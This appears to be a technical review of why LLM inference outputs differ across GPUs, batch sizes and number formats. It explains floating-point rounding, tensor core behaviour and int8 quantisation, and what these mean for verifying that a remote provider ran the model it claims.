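# Deterministic inference on mixed hardware and the verification of remote model outputs

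## Background: remote inference, number formats and what a verifier wants to know

Inference means running a trained model to get an output. Most users of large language models send their prompts over the internet to a company, called the provider or worker. The provider runs the model on its own accelerators (graphics processors, or GPUs, and similar chips) and returns text with a statement of which model wrote it. The party that wants to check this statement is the verifier. A verifier may be a customer, an auditor, or a developer who pays strangers to run a model on their own machines and produce rollouts, which are complete model-written texts used as training data for reinforcement learning.

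The provider controls everything between the prompt and the answer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, and Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, list changes that a provider could make without telling anyone:

- It may run another model: a smaller or older one, one with layers removed, or a cheap substitute that takes over only when traffic is heavy.
- It may run the right model at lower precision, with 8 or 4 bits per weight where it advertised 16, or compress the working memory that the model keeps of earlier text.
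- It may change the prompt, by adding hidden instructions, dropping earlier turns of a conversation or cutting the amount of reasoning it allows.
- It may change the sampling settings, which govern how the next word is picked, or let a small model draft the text and skip the check by the large one.
- It may replace the text itself, with a stored answer to a similar request or, in a case that *NanoZK* (2026) includes, a precomputed answer that ignores the prompt altogether.

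Most of these save money. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, modelled the cost of serving Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, on GPUs rented at two dollars an hour. A million tokens (word pieces) cost $0.70 with 16-bit weights, $0.37 with 8-bit weights and $0.23 with 4-bit weights. A provider that sells the 16-bit model but runs the 4-bit one would cut its costs by two thirds, and its customers would get text faster, at 122 tokens a second instead of 83.

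*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, and detected substitution of other models for the ones advertised. The audit found the services through academic citations and GitHub stars, so the sample may not represent the whole market. Honest mistakes can look much like substitution from outside. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 whose tool calls reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being picked, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts.

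*One Token Is Enough* (2026) states the usual assumption that a cheating provider wants to minimise its costs without getting caught. A check can deter such a provider without making cheating impossible, as long as passing the check with a cheap model costs as much as running the real one. This reasoning fails for a provider with another motive. For example, a provider that slips advertising into the hidden instructions pays full price for the computation and makes its money from the advertising.

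A verifier needs a precise promise to check against, which Karvonen and colleagues call the specification. It covers the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the random seed. The verifier recomputes the output and checks whether harmless numerical noise alone explains any differences from the provider's version. This requires the weights and the full prompt. Customers of a closed model have neither the weights nor the hidden part of the prompt, so Song turns to proofs. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, notes that both proofs of inference and TOPLOC's activation check require the provider to take part. Without the provider's help, a customer can still compare samples of answers statistically.

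### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The vector a layer produces for a token is called an activation. After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication turns the final activation into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary.

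The program then has to choose. Under greedy choice it takes the token with the highest logit. Under sampling it adds some randomness, and most modern inference software does this with a method called the Gumbel-Max trick. For each token $i$ it draws a random number $g_i$ from a particular bell-like distribution, and it picks

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logit and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the randomness counts. At $T = 0$ the rule reduces to greedy choice. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a seed, so anyone with the same seed gets the same $g_i$. With the seed fixed, sampling is as deterministic as greedy choice: the same logits always give the same token.

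The chosen token is added to the text, and the procedure runs again for the next one. Each step takes the earlier tokens as input, so a single different token can change the rest of the answer.

### Prefill and decode

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the accelerator processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass, because they are all available at the start. In decode, it generates new tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. It stores the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

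Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that prefill is limited by arithmetic and decode by memory. During decode, the chip must fetch all the weights for every token and uses them only once per fetch.

Llama 3 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and an Nvidia H100 GPU reads at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes nearly 5 milliseconds. Decoding for a single user reads them once per token, so a thousand tokens take almost 5 seconds. A verifier that has the finished text can process all thousand tokens in one prefill pass, which reads the weights only once. The arithmetic, about two operations per weight per token, takes about 16 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. The pass produces the activations and logits the verifier needs at every position.

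That 300-fold gap overstates the verifier's advantage, because real providers batch requests from many users and fetch the weights once for the whole batch. *SARATHI* (2023) found that, for LLaMA-13B on an Nvidia A6000, a decoded token took 200 times as long as a prefill token with one request in the batch, 100 times as long with two and 16.7 times as long with eighteen. For well-run services with short prompts, Erdil estimates that hardware utilisation is three to five times lower in decode than in prefill. A full check therefore takes perhaps a fifth to a third as much hardware time as the original work. Spot checks take even less, and Karvonen and colleagues argue that they are enough to catch systematic faults, which show up in any random sample of outputs.

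Prefill and decode carry out the same mathematics but may group the additions differently, so a verifier that saves compute by checking decoded output with prefill can get slightly different numbers, even on the provider's own chip.

### Floating-point numbers

An accelerator has to fit every weight and activation into a fixed number of bits. A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. It has a sign bit $s$, an exponent $e$ that sets the size, and a mantissa $m$ that holds the digits:

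$$x = (-1)^s \times (1.m)_2 \times 2^{\,e-\text{bias}}$$

The bias is a constant that lets the exponent go negative. The leading 1 takes up no storage, since every number except zero and the numbers closest to it has one.

The 16-bit format bf16 has seven mantissa bits. It represents π with a sign of 0, an exponent of 1 after subtracting the bias, and mantissa bits 1001001, or 73/128. That gives 2 × (1 + 73/128) = 3.140625. The next larger bf16 number is 3.15625. The distance between two neighbouring numbers is called the spacing, or a unit in the last place. It doubles at every power of two, so large numbers are further apart than small ones.

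| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Spacing just above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 1, 8, 23 | 0.00000012 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 1, 5, 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 1, 8, 7 | 0.0078 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Google developed bf16 for machine learning. It has the same range as fp32 but less precision, which is a sensible trade for neural networks. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments at Google in which training was more sensitive to exponent range than to precision.

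The exact result of an addition or multiplication is seldom a representable number, so the hardware has to round it. Under the IEEE 754 standard, which governs ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the default is to return the nearest representable number, choosing the one with the even mantissa in a tie. The error in one operation is then at most half the spacing between representable numbers, which can still be large in bf16. Between 256 and 512 the spacing is 2, so 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258 and is rounded to 256. Boldo and colleagues write that the special units for machine learning are "nowhere near" compliance with the standard and often lack clear documentation of their arithmetic.

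Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits still. An int8 value is a whole number from −127 to 127 (some versions also use −128). Multiplying it by a shared factor, called the scale, gives the number it represents. Int4 works the same way with whole numbers from −7 to 7 or from −8 to 7. An fp8 value is an eight-bit floating-point number with either four exponent bits and three mantissa bits (E4M3) or five and two (E5M2). *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, the correction signals used in training.

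Even the result of converting a number into such a format can depend on the software. The largest E4M3 value is 448. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats with test cases, records that an input of 1000 becomes 448 under one convention and "not a number" under another, and that the industry specification permits both.

### Long sums and the last bits

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and a matrix multiplication is a large collection of sums. If $x$ is an activation with $K$ entries and $W$ is a matrix of weights, each entry of the result is

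$$y_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k W_{kj}$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 entries. Multiplying it by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes 4,096 sums of 4,096 products each. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, count 224 weight matrices in the model's layers, and every token passes through all of them. The chip keeps each sum's running total in a register called an accumulator, often in fp32, then rounds the total to a shorter format such as bf16 for the next step.

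Each of those additions may round, and the rounding depends on the order of the terms. Two chips that add the same products in different orders can therefore get results that differ in the last bits, even if both are working correctly.

Such a difference usually doesn't change the output, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. Between 8 and 16, adjacent bf16 values are 0.0625 apart, so if a program holds its logits in that format, scores of 12.5 and 12.4375 are neighbours. If the lower score rises by two steps, its token wins instead, and the rest of the answer may change with it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt, with the same software and model (Qwen3-235B), produced 80 different texts.

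A verifier who requires an identical result will therefore accuse honest providers. A verifier who allows some difference has little room in setting the limit. Karvonen and colleagues found that, with a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched between an honest provider and the verifier. When the provider departed slightly from the specification, often more than 95% still matched. A check on a short answer that allows every honest mismatch may also miss a good deal of cheating, and a provider who knows the limit can try to stay just inside it.

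Engineers have tried four approaches to this problem. They can remove the noise by making every machine do the same additions in the same order and return the same bits. They can record the provider's hardware, software and order of work in enough detail to replay the run exactly on a matching setup. They can accept the noise, as TOPLOC does when it compares the largest activations, and pass any output within a set tolerance of the verifier's recomputation. Or they can avoid a re-run by having the provider supply either a mathematical proof of the computation or a statement of which program ran, signed by tamper-resistant hardware.

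## Why floating-point results differ between accelerators

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result. In bf16, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256 each time. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258, the exact answer. The results differ because the amount lost to rounding at each step depends on how large the running total is.

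The longer a sum, the more results it can produce depending on the order of addition. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He took eight 64-bit numbers that cancel to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. Higher precision makes such errors smaller but does not make addition associative. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives one sum (0.0016, 0.0027 and 1) whose result depends on the order in bf16 but not in fp32, and another (0.1, −0.1 and 0.2) whose result depends on it in both.

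Two accelerators can produce different results because their software groups the terms of a sum differently, or because their circuits cut off different bits when they add.

### How a kernel chooses its reduction order

An A100 GPU has 108 active cores and an H100 has 132, and a matrix multiplication kernel has to divide the work among them. Kernels usually cut the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assign each tile to one core, which computes each sum in it from beginning to end. A 1,024 × 1,024 output has only 64 tiles of 128 × 128, so more than half of an H100's cores would be idle.

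A matrix multiplication can also split the summed dimension across cores, a technique called split-K. For a sum of 4,096 products, one core might add the first 2,048 while another adds the rest, and a final step adds the two partial sums. This groups the additions differently from one long sum, so the last bits can change. Splitting helps most when there are few tiles, as with the short, wide matrices produced by decoding for a few users. A variant, stream-K, splits different tiles at different places to balance the load, so even a request's position in the batch can affect its numbers.

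Attention has the same problem along the sequence dimension, because it sums over earlier tokens. Thinking Machines gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the key-value cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 together, it needs four. This is one way prefill and decode end up grouping the same additions differently. When the cache is long, kernels also divide it among the cores, and the number of parts often depends on how busy the chip is.

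Splitting a model that is too large for one GPU can also change its results. Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among several GPUs. For some matrices, each GPU sums its share of the terms and the GPUs then add their partial sums, so the grouping of terms depends on the number of GPUs. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two. Pipeline parallelism puts whole layers on each GPU, so no sum is split between GPUs. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, used this method and got the same bits from Mistral Small 3, an open model, on one, two and four A100s.

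Users seldom choose which kernel multiplies their matrices. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, selects from many kernels by unpublished rules that depend on the matrix shape, the number format, the library version and the chip. Other software uses autotuning, which times several candidates on the user's machine and keeps the fastest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports running the same autotuning search on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The three chips ended up with the same configuration for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single chip changed the configuration for one shape in nine, because some candidates were almost equally fast.

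They also ran seven test multiplications in cuBLAS with all arithmetic in fp32. No test gave the same bits on all three chips, and the A100 and L40S results differed on all seven. Where two chips' results differed, between 88% and 99% of the output entries were different, though by at most five millionths of the output's scale. The few matches were between chips for which cuBLAS had selected the same kernel.

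### Random order and fixed order

Many engineers attribute varying outputs to the parallelism of GPUs. On this account, thousands of threads finish in an unpredictable order, and the chip adds their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues likewise attribute the order of a sum to thread scheduling.

When many cores use atomic additions to update the same memory location, the hardware guarantees that every value is added, but not in what order. Floating-point rounding depends on that order, so two runs on one chip with identical input can give different bits, and no record of the settings would let anyone predict them.

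Thinking Machines quotes the passage from Yuan and colleagues and argues that it misses the main cause. In its first test, Thinking Machines multiplied the same two bf16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same bits every time. The forward pass of a language model (one run through its layers) usually contains no atomic additions. A kernel normally has enough tiles to keep the cores busy without splitting a sum, and one that does split a sum can combine the parts in a fixed order with very little loss of speed.

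The batch varies because a server processes together whatever requests happen to arrive together. The number of requests sets the shape of the matrices, which determines the kernel, the tile size and how the work is split. A script in the post multiplies one row by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The results differ by as much as 1,669, about a thousandth of the largest entry. The input makes large terms nearly cancel, which magnifies the rounding error. Repeating the script gives exactly the same difference.

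Such a server is deterministic in the strict sense that the same complete set of requests always produces the same outputs. But a customer does not see or control the other requests, so the output looks random to them. According to the post, this is true of CPUs and Google's TPUs as well as GPUs.

The best-known evidence is a test by Thinking Machines, which Karvonen and colleagues cite. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generated 1,000 tokens each time with greedy decoding, and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With kernels that keep the same reduction order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This result ties the variation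 to batch size, although the test covers only one prompt and one model.

Cankaya tested the claim more widely, using unmodified versions of two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the chip model, software versions, number format, parallelism and batch size stayed the same. Separate A100 cards rented from two hosting companies also gave identical bits, which rules out manufacturing differences as a cause, at least for those cards. The one exception was a set of kernels that unpack integer-quantised weights with atomic additions. One quantised version of Qwen3 8B gave varying probabilities with such a kernel, but the probabilities were stable after a switch to a different kernel.

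In these experiments, the number of other requests in the batch affected a request's numerical results, but their content never did. Neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave bitwise identical results. In prefill, batch size had no effect once the sequence was longer than about 4,000 tokens, apparently because the matrices were then large enough that the library always used the same kernel. Changing software versions had less predictable effects. Going from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, shifted activations by 1 to 5%, while going from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100.

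Cankaya roughly ranks the causes by size: number format and precision first, then the attention kernel, then the chip model, and finally prefill versus decode, batch size and tensor parallelism. Measurements by Cooper and colleagues fit the placement of chip model above batch size. In bf16 on a single GPU, changing the composition of the batch changed up to 25% of greedy answers, depending on the model and the benchmark. Across three chips, the answer text differed on at least one chip for 31 to 100% of problems. The two results are not strictly comparable, because a problem counts towards the second if any two chips disagree.

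A verifier cannot replay an order of operations that depends on a race between cores, but if the order follows from the configuration, anyone who knows the chip, software, parallelism and batch size can in principle reproduce it.

### Inside a tensor core

Software controls the order of additions only down to a certain level. Below that, special circuits (tensor cores on Nvidia chips, matrix cores on AMD chips) do most of the arithmetic. Each circuit adds several products and a running total together in one step.

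Because the manufacturers leave the details undocumented, researchers have treated the chips as black boxes. They feed in numbers chosen to expose a particular kind of rounding, write a software model of the circuit, and compare model and chip on random inputs until the two always agree. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, did this for ten GPU architectures, with over a million sets of inputs per instruction. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, did it for eleven Nvidia GPUs. Their accounts of the A100 with 16-bit inputs agree:

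1. The circuit multiplies eight pairs of numbers exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the eight products and the running total.
3. It shifts the other terms right to line up with that exponent, in a window of 26 bits (two before the binary point and 24 after), and drops every bit that falls off the end.
4. It adds the nine aligned terms exactly, as if they were whole numbers, so their order within the step makes no difference.
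5. It converts the sum to fp32, again dropping surplus bits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

Suppose the running total is 1 and each of the eight products is 2⁻²⁵. On the A100, each product falls one bit past the end of the window, so all eight are lost and the total stays at 1. The H100's window is one bit longer, so it keeps all eight products and returns the exact answer, 1 + 2⁻²².

The result can even depend on which factors are multiplied to give a product. Khattak and Mikaitis had the A100 add 2.25 to three small products, one of 2⁻²³ and two of 2⁻²⁴. The chip returned 2.25 + 2⁻²² when 2.25 was entered as 1.5 × 1.5, but only 2.25 when it was entered as 1 × 2.25. The circuit leaves the product of 1.5 and 1.5 with the exponent of its factors, while the input 2.25 already has an exponent one higher. The higher exponent shifts the range of bits the adder keeps up by one, which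 cuts off the smallest terms.

The table shows how several accelerator generations behave with 16-bit inputs and fp32 output. The Nvidia rows come from Khattak and Mikaitis, and the AMD rows come from *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026).

| Chip | Products per step | Bits kept after the binary point | Final rounding to fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 4 | 23 | surplus bits dropped |
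| Nvidia A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | surplus bits dropped |
| Nvidia H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | surplus bits dropped |
| AMD MI100 | 4 (fp16) or 2 (bf16) | all | to nearest |
| AMD MI250 | 4, or 2 for some bf16 instructions | no shared window: fp32 additions in pairs | to nearest |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24 for the products | to nearest |

A sum of 4,096 products takes 512 steps on an A100 and 256 on an H100, and both lose bits along the way. The order of the steps also matters because, as Cankaya points out, the running total helps set the window of bits kept for the next block. This window can be much shorter with fp8 inputs. Khattak and colleagues conclude that software settings cannot make different matrix units reproduce each other's results. However, the L40S and A100 handle 16-bit inputs identically, so any differences between their results on those inputs must arise elsewhere, such as in the choice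 of kernel.

AMD's MI300X also rounds in a different direction from Nvidia's chips. It adds the products first, then adds the running total, and it rounds down, towards minus infinity, when it aligns the two. When Xie and colleagues had it compute 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001, it returned −0.25, because it rounded down the small negative number, which was far below the last bit of the window. An instruction that rounds towards zero or to the nearest value returns 0.

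Published accounts of the rounding disagree in places. Earlier tests indicated that the MI100 keeps three extra bits during alignment, while Khattak and colleagues found that it loses no bits. For the MI300X, Xie and colleagues say the chip rounds down after 31 bits when it aligns the sum of the products with a larger running total. Khattak and colleagues say it rounds down after 32 bits and then rounds down again, which can make the figure look like 31. Xie and colleagues' text is less accurate on this point than their published code, which already behaves as Khattak and colleagues describe.

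Xie and colleagues call Nvidia's method rounding to zero, and Khattak and Mikaitis call it truncation. The two are the same if the circuit stores a number's sign separately. In two's complement, the usual way of storing negative whole numbers, dropping the last bits of a negative number rounds it down instead. Xie and colleagues suggest that rounding down would therefore be the natural choice for a chip that works in two's complement.

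"Bit-accurate" in this literature means that nobody has yet found a mismatch. Khattak and Mikaitis estimate that a sum of 16 products of 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, so ten million random tests cover almost none of them. A user of their software reported a mismatch on GitHub, which led them to discover a rule for extremely small products. Such products should rarely affect a language model, but they could matter to a verifier who requires every bit to match.

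Operations other than matrix multiplication also cause differences inside the chip. Attention uses exponentials to turn scores into weights, and the normalisation steps between layers use reciprocal square roots. The IEEE 754 standard does not require correctly rounded exponentials, and Nvidia's chips compute exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots in separate units with built-in lookup tables. Cankaya found that these units are deterministic, but their results can be up to two spacings from the correctly rounded value, and their tables vary by architecture. The sines and cosines that encode a token's position come from software libraries whose results also differ slightly. A compiler may also merge a multiplication and the following addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. A CPU program Cankaya wrote to model all these details matched every intermediate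 value of a feed-forward block from Qwen3-4B on four Nvidia chips, so this list of causes seems complete for at least that block.

### From a last bit to a different text

A difference in one layer's output feeds into every later layer and may grow. Cooper and colleagues traced one such case on the H100, A100 and L40S. They had already made the large matrix multiplications identical on all three chips, so the first difference came from the attention kernel in the first layer, where the H100's output differed from the other two by about 6 × 10⁻⁸. This changed one of 381,426 generated tokens. The two leading tokens were exactly tied on the H100, so the program took the one that comes first in the vocabulary, while on the A100 and L40S one led by less than four millionths. The final answer to the problem stayed the same.

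Mixture-of-experts models can also enlarge small numerical differences through routing. In some or all of their layers, many feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the usual single one, and each token passes through only a few of them. A router, which is a small matrix multiplication, scores every expert, and the model adds the outputs of the highest-scoring experts, weighted by their scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last selected spot, a change in the last bit of a score can swap one for the other. The token then passes through different weights, and its activation can change by far more than a rounding error.

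Routing does not create differences by itself. Cankaya got identical probabilities from repeated runs of several mixture-of-experts models under fixed conditions. It is unclear how much routing adds to the differences in practice. Yuan and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues measured only models without experts. The Feynman test included Qwen3-235B, which is a mixture-of-experts model, but did not separate the effect of routing from other effects.

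At the last layer, what counts is how the size of the noise compares with the lead of the top token. Cooper and colleagues define the margin $g$ as the gap between the two highest logits, and the shift $\Delta$ as the change in that gap from chip A to chip B:

$$g = \ell_1 - \ell_2, \qquad \Delta = g_A - g_B$$

Greedy decoding picks a different token only if the shift in logits between chips is larger than the margin between the top two tokens and favors the second. Over 2.6 million generated tokens, the median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, far too large for rounding to reverse. But about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1, where the first token is at most about 10% more probable than the second. The median shift between chips in bf16 was 0.063, which could change the token at some of these positions.

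The chance of a flip at one position is then about half the chance that the margin is smaller than the shift, since only one direction of shift threatens the leader. If $p$ is that chance, an answer of $L$ tokens diverges somewhere with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^L$$

With a shift of 0.063, roughly 0.6% of positions are exposed, which makes $p$ about 0.003. An answer of 100 tokens would then diverge about a quarter of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 95% of the time. Cooper and colleagues applied the full version of this calculation to their data and predicted rates that were typically 1.5 times the measured ones.

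When the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, numerical noise can change which one is chosen. The share of positions where this can happen is proportional to the noise, so ten times more precision gives about a tenth as many flips. Only bit-identical results eliminate them entirely.

Yuan and colleagues report a case in which the most likely next word after the same text changed between two runs. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. These probabilities imply that the difference between the two words' logits fell from about 0.125 to almost zero. Adjacent bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart.

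The paper's main experiment ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, covering two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Two were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and could use up to 32,768 tokens. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in bf16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across configurations, or nearly three problems. The length of its answer to the same question had a standard deviation of 9,189 tokens on average. The abstract describes these standard deviations as "up to 9% variation" and a 9,000-token difference, but the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger.

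The two ordinary chat models, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, varied by less than two points in accuracy and by about 120 to 210 tokens in output length. With all arithmetic in fp32, all four models had essentially no variation on AIME'24. Using fp16 reduced the spread in accuracy for one reasoning model and increased it for the other, which is not surprising with only 30 problems.

Accuracy understates how often the text changes, because different wordings can lead to the same final answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the Qwen-7B reasoning model's responses diverged somewhere across the 12 configurations in bf16, against 2.2% in fp32. This is compatible with the 98% match rate of Karvonen and colleagues, because their verifier feeds the provider's text through the model and compares one position at a time, so a flip at one position does not carry over to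 the next. If the verifier generated its own response and compared the two texts, nearly everything after the first flip could count as a mismatch.

Differences in the prompt text can be mistaken for hardware noise. The standard prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues let a set of test runs continue past midnight, the date changed, and up to 37.6% of the prompts gave outputs that differed between GPUs but would otherwise have matched. They fixed the date for all the results they reported.

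## What quantisation changes: exact integer sums, inexact scales

Integer quantisation makes a model's sums less dependent on order, even though it uses fewer bits per number than floating point. Adding integers needs no rounding, so a sum of int8 products is the same in every order and grouping, provided the register is large enough to hold it. Quantised runs can still differ because of the other steps: converting activations to integer codes, applying the scales afterwards, and everything the model still computes in floating point. They can also differ when the model uses formats such as fp8, which have few bits but are not integers.

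### How long an int8 sum can be

In a common scheme called W8A8, both weights and activations are int8. The program computes a scale $s_a$ for each token and uses it to turn the token's activation into whole-number codes $q_k$. Each output of the layer has its own fixed scale $s_w$ and weight codes $w_k$. The layer then computes

$$y = s_a\, s_w \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k w_k$$

The chip adds the products in a 32-bit integer accumulator. When the sum is complete, the kernel converts it to fp32, multiplies it by the two scales and rounds the result to bf16. Programmers call these last steps the epilogue.

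Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, calculates how many products fit in the accumulator. In the quantised Qwen3 models that Chen studied, weight codes went down to −128 while activation codes stayed between −127 and 127. No product could therefore exceed 128 × 127 = 16,256 in size, which gives

$$\Bigl|\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k w_k\Bigr| \le 16{,}256\,K < 2^{31} \quad \text{for } K \le 132{,}104$$

If both codes could reach −128, the largest product would be 16,384 and the limit would be 131,071. The longest sum in these models has 12,288 products, less than a tenth of either limit. The largest total Chen observed was 2,374,517, about 1/900 of the accumulator's maximum. fp32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), so converting the observed totals to fp32 loses nothing.

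Within the limit, a kernel can split the sum among cores in any way without changing any bit of the result. Even atomic additions would be safe, because integers give the same total in any order. Chen tested this on a GPU with sums of up to 32,768 products, including the most extreme codes, and every total matched a 64-bit calculation.

### Saturation and rounded partial sums

An overflow makes a sum wrong, but doesn't always make it depend on the order of addition. Some registers wrap around, as a car's odometer goes from 99,999 to 0, and give the same result in any order. Others saturate, meaning they stop at their largest value, so the order matters. With a maximum of 127, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27 because the first sum stops at 127, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100.

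Some older Intel processors saturate partway through an int8 sum. Their fastest instruction multiplies two pairs of 8-bit numbers and stores the sum of the products in 16 bits, with a maximum of 32,767. Intel's *Nuances of int8 Computations* gives the example of 255 × 127 + 255 × 127, which should be 64,770 but comes out as 32,767. The instruction also requires one input to be unsigned. When both are signed, Intel's library adds 128 to one of them and subtracts the surplus at the end, so 127 × 127 + 127 × 127 comes out as 255 instead of 32,258. An exact sequence of instructions runs at half the speed. Later chips with the DL Boost extension add the products directly in 32 bits and get the exact answer.

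Whether a sum hits the 16-bit ceiling depends on how the software pairs the products. The products 200 × 90 and 210 × 90 add up to 36,900, which is over the ceiling, but either one fits if paired with a small product. OpenVINO's *Saturation (overflow) Issue Workaround* says that nobody can predict the resulting loss of accuracy, because most of the computation runs in parallel. The library's more recent guide, from the UXL Foundation, still warns that int8 results may vary slightly by architecture.

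Order also matters when a program rounds partial results before adding them. Suppose three cores each compute a partial sum of 5, and the output format can store only multiples of 4. If each core rounds first, the total is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If the cores add first, the exact total of 15 rounds to 16. Something similar can happen in a quantised model when each scale covers only part of a sum, because the kernel must multiply each part's integer total by its scale before adding the parts in floating point.

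### Identical image classifiers on different ARM chips

*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) tests whether exact sums can make a whole network reproducible. The researchers ran image classifiers on Raspberry Pi computers, whose ARM chips have no saturating instruction like Intel's. Of the two chips in the main test, the newer can add four int8 products in one instruction and the older cannot. Two standard networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, returned identical bytes on both chips for all 500 test images. For 50 of the images, the researchers also compared every intermediate result, including the raw 32-bit totals, and found no difference.

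Their evidence that the chips ran different code is indirect. Switching ResNet50V2 from fp32 to int8 made it five times faster on the newer chip and no faster on the older one, as one would expect if only the newer chip used the four-product instruction.

In a smaller network running in fp32, switching the software library on a single chip changed the output for all 1,000 test images, although the predicted label never changed. On average, only 15 of the 23 mantissa bits matched. The int8 version gave the same bytes with both libraries and on all four computers. When the researchers quantised only the input image, the two libraries' outputs matched at the first layer but differed at the next convolution. They matched through the last layer only when the network converted every layer's output back to 8-bit codes.

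Language models are harder to make reproducible than the image classifiers, which use scales fixed in advance from sample images. The language models in Chen's experiments compute activation scales as they run. Language models also compute attention, normalisation and the final layer in floating point, unless the whole engine works in integers.

### The order of the scales

Two kernels with the same integer total can still return different outputs, because the epilogue multiplies the total by two scales and kernels may order the multiplications differently. One may compute (total × $s_a$) × $s_w$, and another total × ($s_a$ × $s_w$).

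Suppose that the hardware keeps only two significant digits, the total is 37 and the scales are 0.31 and 0.27. The first method multiplies 37 by 0.31 to get 11.47, which rounds to 11, then multiplies 11 by 0.27 to get 2.97, which rounds to 3.0. The second method multiplies the scales first to get 0.0837, which rounds to 0.084, then multiplies that by 37 to get 3.108, which rounds to 3.1. In fp32 the discrepancy is tiny, but it can push a value across the midpoint between two bf16 numbers, so the outputs end up one bf16 spacing apart.

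Scales that are powers of two avoid the problem. In binary, multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, just as multiplying a decimal number by 0.1 only moves the decimal point. No digits are lost, so either order gives the same result unless the numbers are close to the limits of the format.

Chen used this fact to find out why two kernels disagree. The inference program vLLM has two interchangeable kernels for int8 layers, one based on Nvidia's CUTLASS library and one written in the Triton language. Chen ran Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, with greedy decoding, and changed only the kernel. The two kernels produced matching texts in 0 of 8 cases in one comparison and 0 of 64 in another with the 1.7B model, and in 0 of 16 with the 8B model. Each kernel reproduced its own 8 texts from the smaller model exactly after a restart, so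 random variation did not cause the mismatch for that model.

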